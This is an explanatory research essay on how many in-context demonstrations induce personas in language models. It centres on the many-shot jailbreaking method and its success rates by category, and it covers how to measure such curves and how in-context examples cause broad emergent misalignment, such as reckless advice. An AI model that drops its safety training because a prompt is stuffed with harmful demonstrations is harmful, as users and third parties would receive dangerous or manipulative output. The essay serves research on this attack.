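# How the number of in-context examples induces a persona in a language model, and whether the curve measures post-training

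## Personas, demonstrations and the many-shot finding

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given all the text before it. When that text is a conversation in which one speaker has a recognisable character, the likely continuations mostly fit that character. Researchers use this to make a model answer as someone other than the polite assistant it plays by default. They put example exchanges in the prompt, each showing the character's behaviour, and then ask a new question. This technique, called persona induction, does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and up to some limit it works better with more examples.

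Each example exchange is a demonstration, or shot. A persona is a character with stable traits that a model's answers can express. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as whatever persists across the documents of one speaker, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona under this definition, because they respond to each kind of situation consistently. A shot curve plots the persona's probability, or a score derived from it, against the number of demonstrations. The best-known shot curves come from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models up to several hundred demonstrations of behaviour that their developers had trained them to avoid.

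### How a model comes by its default character

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast corpus and repeatedly adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a convenient example, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers released every stage of its training. Its pretraining ran to up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one stage of training, and a base checkpoint is a model after pretraining only.

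Training of this kind rewards a model for capturing people. To continue a forum thread well, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out, a model has to simulate the participants' goals, writing styles and dispositions, somewhat as a novelist does. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) puts the idea statistically. The training text comes from many speakers, each in some state *z* (emotions, beliefs, goals) that the text never labels. A model that predicts the next utterance *u* from the context *c* then behaves like a weighted mixture:

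$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(u \mid c, z)$$

The term $p(z \mid c)$ is the weight on a speaker of type *z* given the context *c*. Demonstrations are part of the context, so they can change that weight.

In-context learning is a shift in a model's output that comes from examples in the prompt, with no further training. It can be enough to turn a base checkpoint into a rudimentary assistant, and people once induced the AI assistant persona this way. Marks and colleagues cite a prompt that Askell and colleagues used in 2021, containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. A base model that continues this text will tend to be helpful in the fifteenth.

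Post-training makes the assistant the default, so the fourteen conversations are no longer needed. It usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue next-token training on curated conversations in which the assistant answers well. In preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), they take pairs of answers and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the weight update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grade can come from a model of human preferences or from a mechanical check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

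Two branches of Olmo 3 go through all of these stages from the same base. Olmo 3 Instruct, an instruction-tuned checkpoint, is trained to give short, direct answers. Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning checkpoint, is trained to write out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Another branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Few model families have a released checkpoint for each post-training stage, but *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B as other examples. The labels are also only approximate, because even the base checkpoint was trained on the kind of material used in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instruction data and reasoning traces into a late, 100-billion-token phase of Olmo 3's base training.

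### Probability, log-probability and NLL

Suppose a questionnaire item asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and the persona's answer is "Yes". The model gives "Yes" some probability between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of that probability is the log-probability, which is never above zero, and its negative is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A lower NLL means the model is more likely to answer "Yes". A probability of 0.01 gives an NLL of 4.6, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.01.

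Researchers use this scale because it shows changes in very small probabilities that percentages would hide. If a few demonstrations raise the probability of an answer from 0.0001 to 0.001, a test that samples a few hundred answers will almost certainly miss the change, but the NLL drops from 9.2 to 6.9.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its NLL is the sum of theirs. For example, three tokens with probability 0.5 each make an answer with probability 0.125 and an NLL of 2.08. Long answers therefore have large NLLs. On the plots in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, full-length answers to harmful requests have NLLs of roughly 400 to 560, while those of one-word questionnaire answers range from about 10 down towards 0.001. An NLL of 400 is for one exact wording, and a model can write an answer to the same effect in many other ways, so it doesn't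 mean that the behaviour never happens.

A few very improbable answers can dominate an averaged NLL. If one item has probability 0.5 and another 0.01, the mean probability is about 0.26, but the mean NLL is 2.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.07.

### The result of 2024

A jailbreak is a method of getting a model past the limits its developer trained into it. Anil and colleagues tested a simple one that puts many demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt. Growth in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, made this newly practical. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the plain-language companion to the paper, reports that the typical window was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and that some models accepted a million or more by April 2024.

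The experiments covered three kinds of behaviour: compliance with requests that break a developer's usage policy, malign answers to yes/no personality questionnaires, and insulting replies to harmless questions. Anil and colleagues gave the psychopathy questionnaire to five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Most of the other tests used Claude 2.0 alone. For the policy-breaking requests, a classifier judged each answer. The percentages of harmful answers from Claude 2.0, rounded here to one decimal place, were as follows.

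| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

In the deceptive category, the rate rose from 0.39% at one demonstration to 18% at 32 and 73% at 205, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens. The top rows, which have the fewest demonstrations, are weak evidence. Before rounding, every entry is a whole multiple of 1/256, so 0.39% looks like a single answer. The classifier also agreed with human labels only about 98% of the time, so its error rate exceeds most of the rates at eight demonstrations or fewer. Neither problem can explain the much larger rise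 from 32 demonstrations onwards.

At 32 demonstrations, the deceptive category has more than twice the rate of the discrimination category, but at 128 its rate is 13 points lower. Which behaviour appears easier to induce therefore depends on the number of demonstrations, which is a good reason to look at whole curves rather than at a rate for one prompt length.

The other two kinds of behaviour took fewer demonstrations to induce. The rate of insulting replies passed 50% at around eight demonstrations and 90% at 256. On the psychopathy questionnaire, all five models approached 100% beyond about 128 demonstrations, although Llama 2's 4,096-token window limited how many it could take. Claude 2.0 did the same on four more sets of items, covering narcissism, Machiavellianism, resource acquisition and the view that ends justify means. So at the same prompt length, a model could give the demonstrated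 answer to almost every questionnaire item and still refuse more than half of the requests in some categories. My guess is that this reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than a difference in character, because a one-word answer requires much less than a page of prose that the model has been trained to refuse.

The rates in the table should not be applied to current systems, because all five models have been superseded and Anthropic had already put some mitigations in place when it published. Claude 2 was retired in July 2025, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Anthropic Claude 2 and Sonnet 3 models*, which relays Anthropic's documentation. The general shape of the curve has held up somewhat better. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) repeated the questionnaire experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,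 a small open model from 2024, with three of the "dark" personality traits and two personas built on moral nihilism. The probability of the persona's answer rose slowly, then fast, then levelled off, all within 128 demonstrations.

### Two readings

On the selection reading, the demonstrations pick out a character already latent in the model, while on the pattern reading they teach it a way of answering that need not involve a character.

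Marks and colleagues give the fullest statement of the selection reading. In their account, a language model learns a large repertoire of characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Anything the Assistant does in the text is then evidence about what sort of character it is. Bigelow and colleagues quantify this account. The persona starts with a low weight, each demonstration raises its odds, and the language model switches to it when the accumulated evidence outweighs the low starting weight. Their fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out answer probabilities. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the same scheme but estimates the weight on each persona from the language model's internal activations instead of from yes/no answers.

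There is decent evidence that latent characters exist. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in activation space for character traits form within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining and can still be used to steer the finished instruct models. Marks and colleagues also cite experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which in-context examples of a trait changed the activity along such directions. This is close to the evidence required to support the selection reading, but it doesn't show how much of any given shot curve is due to such changes. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is.

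The pattern reading draws on older work on classification tasks. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones and found that performance barely fell. Much of the benefit came from showing the model what inputs look like, which answers are available, and how to lay them out. If demonstrations can help this much without correct labels, a run of questionnaire answers might likewise establish a pattern of answering without inducing a persona.

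*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) then separated task recognition, which means identifying a familiar task from the look of the examples, from task learning, which means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. The paper used random labels to isolate recognition. To isolate learning, it replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that nothing from pretraining could help. Across 16 datasets and three model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT), recognition stayed flat as demonstrations were added, whereas learning in the larger models kept improving. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) still treats the distinction as basic to the field.

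This is awkward for the selection reading, because persona curves rise over dozens or hundreds of demonstrations, while recognition did not rise at all in these experiments. A defender could reply that nothing had suppressed the tasks Pan and colleagues used, and that their GPT-3 models had no instruction tuning. A sentiment task needs little evidence, but a character that post-training has made very improbable may need a great deal before the model adopts it. Bigelow and colleagues chose their main personas because the model initially gave them a low probability. I find this reply plausible, but it means the selection reading predicts the same rising curve as its rival. Pan and colleagues also concede that learning an arbitrary mapping might turn out to be an advanced form of recognition, which would make the two readings less distinct.

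In the questionnaires that Bigelow and colleagues used, "Yes" is the persona's answer to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a high score can't come from merely repeating "Yes", which would score 50%. But a model could still get near-perfect scores for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, without distinguishing between them, by always giving the answer a decent person would not give.

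The smoothness of the curve cannot show which reading is right either. Anil and colleagues found that the NLL follows a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic) for harmful behaviour. They found much the same when they ran the base model underlying Claude 2.0 on six unrelated benchmarks, including trivia and commonsense questions. Answering trivia involves no suppressed character, so at least part of any shot curve must reflect a general ability to learn from examples, whatever explains the rest.

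### From the curve to post-training

The readings matter because researchers disagree about what post-training does to characters other than the one it trains a model to play. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* claims that post-training removes a model's natural flexibility to take on a personality from context. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) take a milder view in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 roles and found that the default assistant sits at one extreme of the main line of variation, close to roles such as consultant and reviewer and far from bards and ghosts. In the one model whose base version they could compare, the main lines of variation were nearly identical before and after post-training. They conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of this space but "only loosely tethers"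 it there.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that, after training, a model can respond more strongly to personas in general but less strongly to a particular attribute. Narrowing, in which post-training reduces the range of personas a model can be made to play, might therefore be severe for one character and absent for another.

Giving the same demonstrations to a base checkpoint and a post-trained checkpoint from the same family shows how many more the post-trained one needs to take up a persona. The shot curves alone don't show how much of that difference is specific to the persona. If the base checkpoint takes up a persona after six demonstrations and the instruction-tuned one after sixty, post-training may have lowered the persona's starting probability, reduced the effect of each demonstration, or changed how well the model learns from examples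 of any kind, including trivia. Only the first two explanations concern the persona, and if the pattern reading is correct, even they describe a rule for answering questionnaires.

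## Choosing the personas, the demonstrations and the score

The number of demonstrations a checkpoint needs before it takes up a persona depends partly on how the experimenter picks the personas, assembles the prompts, labels the speakers and decides what counts as the persona's answer. Any of these choices can shift the shot curve or change its shape. Two checkpoints are comparable only if the choices affect both in the same way, and some obvious choices affect them differently.

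Anil et al. and Bigelow et al. describe their set-ups in enough detail to copy or criticise, as do Arora, Jurafsky et al. (2024) in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. Arora et al. measured curves for seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and then compared a base checkpoint with its instruction-tuned version.

### The personas

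All three groups took their personality questionnaires from a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 with *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations*. Each item is labelled with the persona's answer. Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 questions per persona, and the persona's answer was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the rest. Anil and colleagues report 2,000 items per trait in the same collection, so it is worth counting the items in the downloaded copy.

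The main panel in Bigelow and colleagues combines the three dark traits, known as the "dark triad", with the two nihilist personas, a subscriber to moral nihilism and a believer that life has no meaning. The nihilists are not necessarily harmful, but post-training suppresses them too. A further set consists of high-prior personas, meaning ones to which the model already gives a fairly high weight before any demonstration: an interest in science, an interest in music and a desire to create allies. (The paper lists Machiavellianism here as well as among the suppressed traits, which looks like a slip.)

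Testing only malign traits can't show narrowing, because developers deliberately train against those traits. If an instruction-tuned checkpoint is slow to take up psychopathy, that may only mean the safety training worked. The same checkpoint might play a pirate or a gloomy poet as readily as its base version does. The nihilist personas help separate the effect of being harmful from the effect of being unlike the Assistant.

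High-prior personas help distinguish suppression of a persona from a general change in how the model learns from examples. Post-training should make an interest in science, for example, more likely, if it has any effect on it. If the instruction-tuned checkpoint still responds less to demonstrations of that interest than the base checkpoint does, a general change is a better explanation than suppression.

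Such personas leave little room for measurement, since the NLL of one that starts at a probability of 0.9 can fall by only 0.11. Bigelow and colleagues found that the curves of high-prior personas sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier. Their fitted model also predicted these curves less well, with a correlation of 0.87 on held-out data against 0.98 for the main panel. Part of that gap may be a ceiling effect, since a nearly flat curve has little variation to predict. Harmless personas that start at a middling probability would be more informative than those at either extreme.

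Reversing the answers in the demonstrations is also a simple control available in every questionnaire. Arora and colleagues modelled each dark trait together with its opposite, using demonstrations of both psychopathic and non-psychopathic answers. The reversal turns a suppressed persona into a favoured one but keeps the topics, vocabulary and prompt length the same, so a difference between the two curves can't come from the statements being hard to read.

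Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations, so that they could fit the whole curve, including the plateau. That was sensible for their purpose, but it is a serious problem for a study of narrowing because it excludes the personas that post-training has put out of reach. Anyone measuring narrowing should fix the panel of personas before looking at any curves and keep those whose curves never rise.

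### Nested prompts

The direct way to measure a curve from 0 to 127 demonstrations is to build a separate prompt for each length, with its own random demonstrations and final question. Some statements are easier than others, so much of the difference between neighbouring points will be due to chance.

Anil and colleagues avoid this with a sliding window. They shuffle the question-answer pairs into one list, then use, for example, pairs 1 to 128 as one long prompt, pairs 2 to 129 as the next, and so on. The model processes each prompt once, and they record the NLL of every answer in it. The average NLL of the first answers across prompts gives the point for zero demonstrations, the average for the second answers gives the point for one, and the average for the 128th answers gives the point for 127.

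One pass is enough because the probability of a token in these models depends only on the tokens before it. The eleventh answer in a prompt of 128 exchanges therefore gets the same probability as it would in a prompt that stopped there.

Separate prompts for every length would contain 1 + 2 + … + 128 = 8,256 exchanges, compared with 128 in the single long prompt. Bigelow and colleagues used only 25 lengths between 0 and 128, closely spaced at the low end and widely spaced at the high end, with 100 random sequences for each length. One set of separate prompts at those lengths still contains 841 exchanges, about 6.5 times as many as one long prompt that covers them all. Close spacing at the low end is worth keeping in any design because large models can begin to match the personas after only a few examples, as Llama-3.1-70B did in the same paper.

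The second benefit is that the model answers mostly the same questions at every length. With 500 windows, it answers the questions in pairs 11 to 510 after 10 demonstrations, and those in pairs 101 to 600 after 100 demonstrations. The two points share 410 of their 500 questions, so the difference between them mostly reflects the extra demonstrations.

Anil and colleagues say that this reduces variance but adds some bias, and that the estimate still converges on the right value as the data grow. The bias comes from the overlap between windows. In the example, neighbouring windows share 127 of their 128 pairs, so 500 windows hold much less information than 500 independent prompts. If one stretch of the list happens to have unusually clear examples of the trait, a whole section of the curve comes out too low. The curve can therefore be smooth but wrong, and error bars that treat the windows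 as independent will be too narrow.

A reasonable remedy is to repeat the procedure with several fresh shuffles and compute the error from the spread between them. Each checkpoint should get the same shuffles, so that subtracting one curve from the other largely cancels item difficulty.

Sampled answers need a different arrangement because the model has to write an answer at the end of each prompt. Anil and colleagues start from a block of the maximum length and remove demonstrations from the front, so every shorter prompt ends with the same question and the same most recent demonstrations. This keeps the question identical across lengths, but each length needs its own prompt, which removes most of the computational saving.

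### Success rate or NLL

For *n* demonstrations, Anil and colleagues define the score as

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right]$$

where the pairs $q_i, a_i$ are the demonstrations, $q^*$ is the new question, $a^*$ is an answer that the experimenter has fixed in advance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws of both. In most of their experiments the new question comes from the same pool as the demonstrations.

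The alternative is a success rate, the share of the model's own answers that a classifier labels as showing the behaviour. For harmful requests, Anil and colleagues made a classifier by giving Claude 2.0 about twelve labelled examples, and they tested it on 2,000 hand-labelled answers. They also used Claude 2.0 to judge whether replies were insulting. In most of these tests, the judge was therefore the same model as the subject. That is tolerable for one model, but a comparison of checkpoints would be better with one fixed judge from another model family, checked by hand on each checkpoint's output, because a classifier that works well on tidy answers may misclassify a base checkpoint's rambling ones.

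Success rates are almost useless at the low end of a curve. In the violent or hateful category, the rate for Claude 2.0 stayed at or near zero up to 16 demonstrations, while the NLL was already falling along a power law. Sampling more answers would help, but measuring a rate of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001 takes about 100,000 samples. Reading the probability from the model takes one pass per prompt.

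Because the NLL refers to one exact wording, it gives a model no credit for voicing the persona in other words. It can also fall without any change in the persona. When an answer is very unlikely to come from any other character, its NLL splits roughly into two parts:

$$-\log P(a^*) \approx -\log P(\text{persona}) - \log P(a^* \mid \text{persona})$$

The first part measures how unlikely the model is to adopt the persona, and the second measures how unlikely this wording is once it has. If the persona starts with a weight of one in 10,000, the first part is 9.2, and full adoption can lower the NLL by at most that much. So if the NLL of a page-long answer drops by 40, at least about 31 of the 40 must come from better prediction of the wording. In the tests on harmful requests, another language model wrote both the demonstrations and the scored answers, so the model under test could pick up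 a consistent style. A steep curve on long answers may therefore largely measure how quickly a model learns a writing style.

One-word questionnaire answers mostly avoid this problem, but they have two smaller ones. The first is that a model may answer neither "Yes" nor "No". For example, an instruction-tuned checkpoint might put 0.9 on the opening of a disclaimer, 0.08 on "No" and 0.02 on the persona's answer, "Yes". The raw probability of "Yes" is then 0.02, with an NLL of 3.9. Dividing it by the total probability of the two permitted answers gives 0.2, with an NLL of 1.6. The first few demonstrations will teach the model to answer in one word, so the raw NLL will drop sharply even if the balance between "Yes" and "No" stays the same. A base checkpoint also spreads its probability over many continuations at first, though for different reasons. Recording both scores shows how much of the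 early fall comes from learning the answer format.

The other problem is that a model may favour one answer whatever the item. If half the items are keyed "Yes" and half "No", a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 on every item has an average probability of 0.5 for the persona's answer, the same as a model that gives each answer 0.5. But its average NLL is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for the other model. A balanced key therefore cancels the bias in the average probability but not in the average NLL, so a checkpoint can look more resistant to a persona merely because it favours "Yes". Separate curves for the items keyed "Yes" and the items keyed "No" reveal this bias.

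As a compromise for longer answers, Arora and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase that signals compliance, instead of using a classifier. This keeps most of the answer's wording out of the score, but a model can comply with a different opening, or begin with the phrase and then refuse. The curves were also much harder to fit. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the typical error of the fitted curves was about 19% to 20% of the average probability on this test, against 1% to 2% on the three dark-triad questionnaires. Some of this gap comes from dividing by a small average, but it is still a reason to use questionnaires where the research question allows them.

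Published curves also differ in how they average over items. Anil and colleagues average log-probabilities, while Bigelow and colleagues average probabilities. A few resistant items can dominate an average of log-probabilities, so comparing a crossover point from one paper with a level from the other requires recomputing both from the item scores.

A practical approach is to measure the NLL of one-word answers for the whole curve and sample written answers at three or four points along it, to check that the persona also appears when the model generates its own text. Neither score applies directly to a model that reasons at length before it answers.

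### Speaker labels and chat templates

An instruction-tuned model is trained to take conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show who is speaking. A base checkpoint generally has no such template, so the experimenter must either format the prompts differently for the two checkpoints or use the same format for both, which will be unsuitable for at least one of them.

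Anil and colleagues tested how much the format matters by changing the speaker labels, for instance to "Question" and "Answer", in the task where the demonstrations contain insulting replies. This substantially changed the fitted curve's intercept, which is the starting level of the NLL. The exponent, which is the rate at which the NLL falls and the slope on a log-log plot, stayed much the same.

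This suggests that intercepts are comparable only between checkpoints that saw the same format. If a base checkpoint with plain labels starts lower than an instruction-tuned one with its chat template, some of the gap may come from the template. Exponents seem safer to compare, but the evidence comes from one task with long answers, where the split above implies that learning the wording may account for most of the fall. Speaker labels could easily affect how fast a model picks up a persona without affecting how fast it picks up wording, so the result can't be assumed to hold for one-word questionnaires without repeating the test on them.

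Using plain labels for both checkpoints solves the matching problem, but it may also weaken the influence of post-training. Anil and colleagues suggest that relabelled prompts may lie outside the range of conversations used in post-training. If so, a comparison in plain text could understate how far post-training has narrowed the model in the format people use.

It is probably best to run both checkpoints both in plain text and with the template. The gap between the checkpoints in plain text shows how much of the post-training effect carries over to an unfamiliar layout, and the change in the base checkpoint's curve between formats shows what the template does by itself. The meaning of "no template" also varies between model families, because some base checkpoints, such as Olmo 3's, were trained on instruction data late in pretraining.

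The first few points of the curve need caution, whatever the format. Anil and colleagues examined a model's activations on conversations with arbitrary words as speaker labels. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations to compute the direction in activation space that separates the assistant's label from the user's, then measured how closely the arbitrary labels aligned with it. The alignment grew over the first few exchanges, whereas with the correct labels it hardly changed. So early demonstrations in an unfamiliar format also teach the model which speaker is which. A base checkpoint may need two or three exchanges to learn this, while an instruction-tuned one given its own template can use those exchanges to learn the persona.

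### Access to the model

Computing the NLL requires log-probabilities, which not every provider supplies. Anil and colleagues left out Google DeepMind's models in 2024 for this reason. They also noted that the chat products of the time, such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai, did not let users insert invented earlier turns, so the experiments needed an API. Providers change what they allow, so access needs checking for each model. An API that returns log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens is a partial solution at best, because a suppressed answer can be missing from the list at the prompt lengths where the NLL is more useful than sampling.

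Open weights remove these obstacles and often include the base checkpoint, which a commercial interface may not offer. Researchers still have to choose a numerical precision. Bigelow and colleagues rounded their models' weights to 4 bits to save memory. Arora and colleagues used 16 bits for the models they ran themselves and an 8-bit version of the 405-billion-weight Llama hosted by Together AI. Rounding alters the output probabilities, so two checkpoints should be run at the same precision before anyone attributes a small difference between them to post-training.

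The operator of a deployed product can add instructions to the checkpoint that the user never sees, or filter what goes in and out. In one of the defences that Anil and colleagues tested, placing a warning before and after the user's text cut the rate of harmful answers with 205 demonstrations from 61% to 2%, with no change to the weights. Someone who measured only the protected version might have concluded that training had almost eliminated the behaviour. Curves from products can be useful for judging products, but they can't support claims about narrowing.

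### The length of the prompt

The context window limits how many demonstrations the curve can cover, and that number depends heavily on the kind of demonstration. In the longest prompts on harmful requests, each demonstration took up about 340 tokens, so a window of 8,000 tokens would hold 23. Arora and colleagues used windows of 4,000 to 8,192 tokens, which allow a long curve only if the answers are one word. If two checkpoints have different windows, the comparison should stop at the largest number of demonstrations that fits in both, because a difference in curve length alone can change the fit.

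The curve should usually stop a little before the context window is full. Arora and colleagues filled the window with demonstrations, using 50 prompts for each model and dataset, and recorded the probability of the right answer at every point. Many models got worse near the end of the window, so they discarded the last 10% of each curve. If they had kept it, the NLL would have stopped falling or started to rise. The fitted curve would then have had a smaller exponent or a higher floor (the NLL that remains however many demonstrations there are), as if the persona were hard to induce.

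The cut removes little of the curve, since the last tenth of the demonstrations takes up only about 2% of the width of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 128. Its exact size is a rule of thumb, though, and models may begin to fail at different points. When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they noted degradation in the base checkpoint. Without a correction, the base checkpoint would seem to take up personas less readily than it does, which would hide some of the narrowing. Running a control task, such as trivia, at the same prompt lengths gives a better cut-off. If the NLL on the trivia questions starts to rise at 6,000 tokens, the persona curve is not trustworthy beyond that length either, and the cut should apply to both checkpoints.

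## Checking that a character was induced and not an answer pattern

A rising shot curve shows that the demonstrations changed the model's answers, but not that the model took up a character. The same curve could come from a model that repeats "Yes", that complies because every earlier answer in the prompt complied, or that works out an arbitrary rule connecting questions to answers. Any claim about narrowing has to account for this, because a checkpoint may have become slower at learning rules without having lost any characters.

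### What a questionnaire can rule out

Balancing the "Yes" and "No" answers rules out the simplest copying, but a model could still follow the rule of giving whatever answer a decent person would not give. It could also reuse the answer to a similar statement in the prompt, since all the statements for one persona share a narrow theme and a new one will often resemble an earlier one.

Bigelow and colleagues provide the best evidence that learning a rule can produce this kind of curve. They asked a model to label sentences from financial news "Positive", "Neutral" or "Negative", but permuted the labels, so that good news might be labelled "Negative", for example. All the demonstrations used the permuted labels, so the model had to learn new meanings in place of the usual ones. These answers don't seem to express a character, since no recognisable sort of person calls good news negative and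 is otherwise normal.

The curve had a similar shape to the persona curves. The Bayesian model that Bigelow and colleagues use for personas predicted the held-out label probabilities with a correlation of 0.96, almost as high as for the main persona panel and higher than for high-prior personas such as an interest in science. A good fit to the Bayesian model is therefore not evidence that the examples induced a character.

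Bigelow and colleagues also steered the language model, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal activations as it runs. Steering towards a persona reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but this is weak evidence that the persona exists inside the model as a distinct thing. Their fitted model also captured the effect of steering between the ordinary and permuted labels, so a direction that makes a behaviour more likely can represent a rule just as well as a character.

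The permuted labels needed substantially more demonstrations than the personas did, as the selection reading predicts if the model already contains the personas but not the new labelling. This is only weak support, because the labelling task also had three possible answers instead of two and required the model to overcome the ordinary meanings of familiar words. A better comparison would use the questionnaire statements with a rule that no character would follow, such as answering "Yes" to statements about other people and "No" to statements about oneself. If the persona curve rose much sooner than the curve for this rule, neither the topic nor the answer format could explain the difference.

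### Changing the topic

If the demonstrations induce a character, its behaviour should carry over to topics that they don't cover. Anil and colleagues tested this with the categories of harmful request described earlier. They kept the final question in the deception category and varied which categories the demonstrations came from. Demonstrations from the discrimination category alone failed to produce deceptive answers, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. The same pattern held for most of the other categories. A separate part of the team, using its own code and a public benchmark, also found that the diversity of the demonstrations mattered.

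The failure of the narrow demonstrations counts against two simple explanations. If the model were only copying compliance, many compliant answers on any subject should have been enough. If any harmful answer were enough to bring out a generally malign character, that character would have answered the deception questions too.

A more careful version of the selection reading does predict the result. Suppose that only two characters could have written the demonstrations, a bigot who helps with discrimination and nothing else (*N*), and someone who helps with anything harmful (*B*). After *n* demonstrations, the odds of *B* against *N* are

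$$\frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(N \mid x)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(N)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid q_i, B)}{P(a_i \mid q_i, N)}$$

where *x* is the whole set of demonstrations, and $q_i$ and $a_i$ are the question and answer in the *i*th. Both characters would give the discriminatory answers, so each factor in the product is about 1. If *B* starts at odds of 1 to 20, it stays there after 10 demonstrations or 200. Now add one compliant answer about illegal goods, which *B* would almost certainly give and *N* would give one time in a hundred. That multiplies the odds by about 100, and *B* becomes the favourite at 5 to 1.

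The calculation works just as well if *N* and *B* are rules. "Comply with requests about discrimination" and "comply with every request" fit the narrow demonstrations equally well, and only varied demonstrations can separate them. Copying from similar examples would also produce this result, because a varied set is more likely to contain something that resembles a deception request. The topic test therefore shows how broadly the model generalises, but not whether it does so through a character. Every question in it still asks for the same kind of act, helping with something harmful.

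### Changing the behaviour

A character should also affect behaviour quite unlike that in the examples. The most relevant work is on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first observed this after fine-tuning. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt could have the same effect. They attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context, an explanation that does not require a persona.

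In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with better controls. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions from a standard set for detecting broad misalignment. They used ten separate sets of examples for each topic. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and an answer counted only if it was clearly misaligned and coherent.

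The financial examples produced misaligned answers 30.6% of the time and the sports examples 32.3%. Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues removed every question related to finance, danger, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35, on topics such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing, the rates were still 28.6% and 31.4%. Human raters who didn't know which condition an answer came from found similar rates on a sample from the full set.

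When the same advice appeared in the prompt as document excerpts to consult, the rate fell below 1% on the full question set. Having harmful text in the prompt was therefore not enough to change the model's behaviour. Demonstrations of false beliefs, which were not harmful advice, also led to misaligned answers about 16% of the time, compared with under 1% when the same claims appeared as documents.

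This is much stronger evidence for a character than any questionnaire curve, but a rule could still explain much of it. In one example, the model answered a question about loneliness after moving abroad with advice to cut off friends and family at home. A reckless character would say that, but so would a model following the rule "give extreme advice, whatever the question". Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction following would also predict their main pattern, since a model that follows its examples would behave badly only when the examples are bad.

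The effect also varied with the number of demonstrations in a way you would not expect from many-shot curves. These are the percentages of coherent answers that were misaligned, from a smaller experiment with one fixed set of examples per topic.

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
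| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

With financial advice, transfer was strongest at two to eight demonstrations, then fell to about a fifth of that level. Liu and colleagues report that refusals rose in the longer prompts, so the model may have detected that something was wrong. A long run of purely financial examples may also make a narrow persona more likely, such as a speaker who is reckless only with money. A single set of examples can't separate these explanations from the effects of prompt length or the choice of examples. Either way, transfer can't be inferred from the curve for the demonstrated behaviour, and a study that checks transfer only at the longest prompt could miss it.

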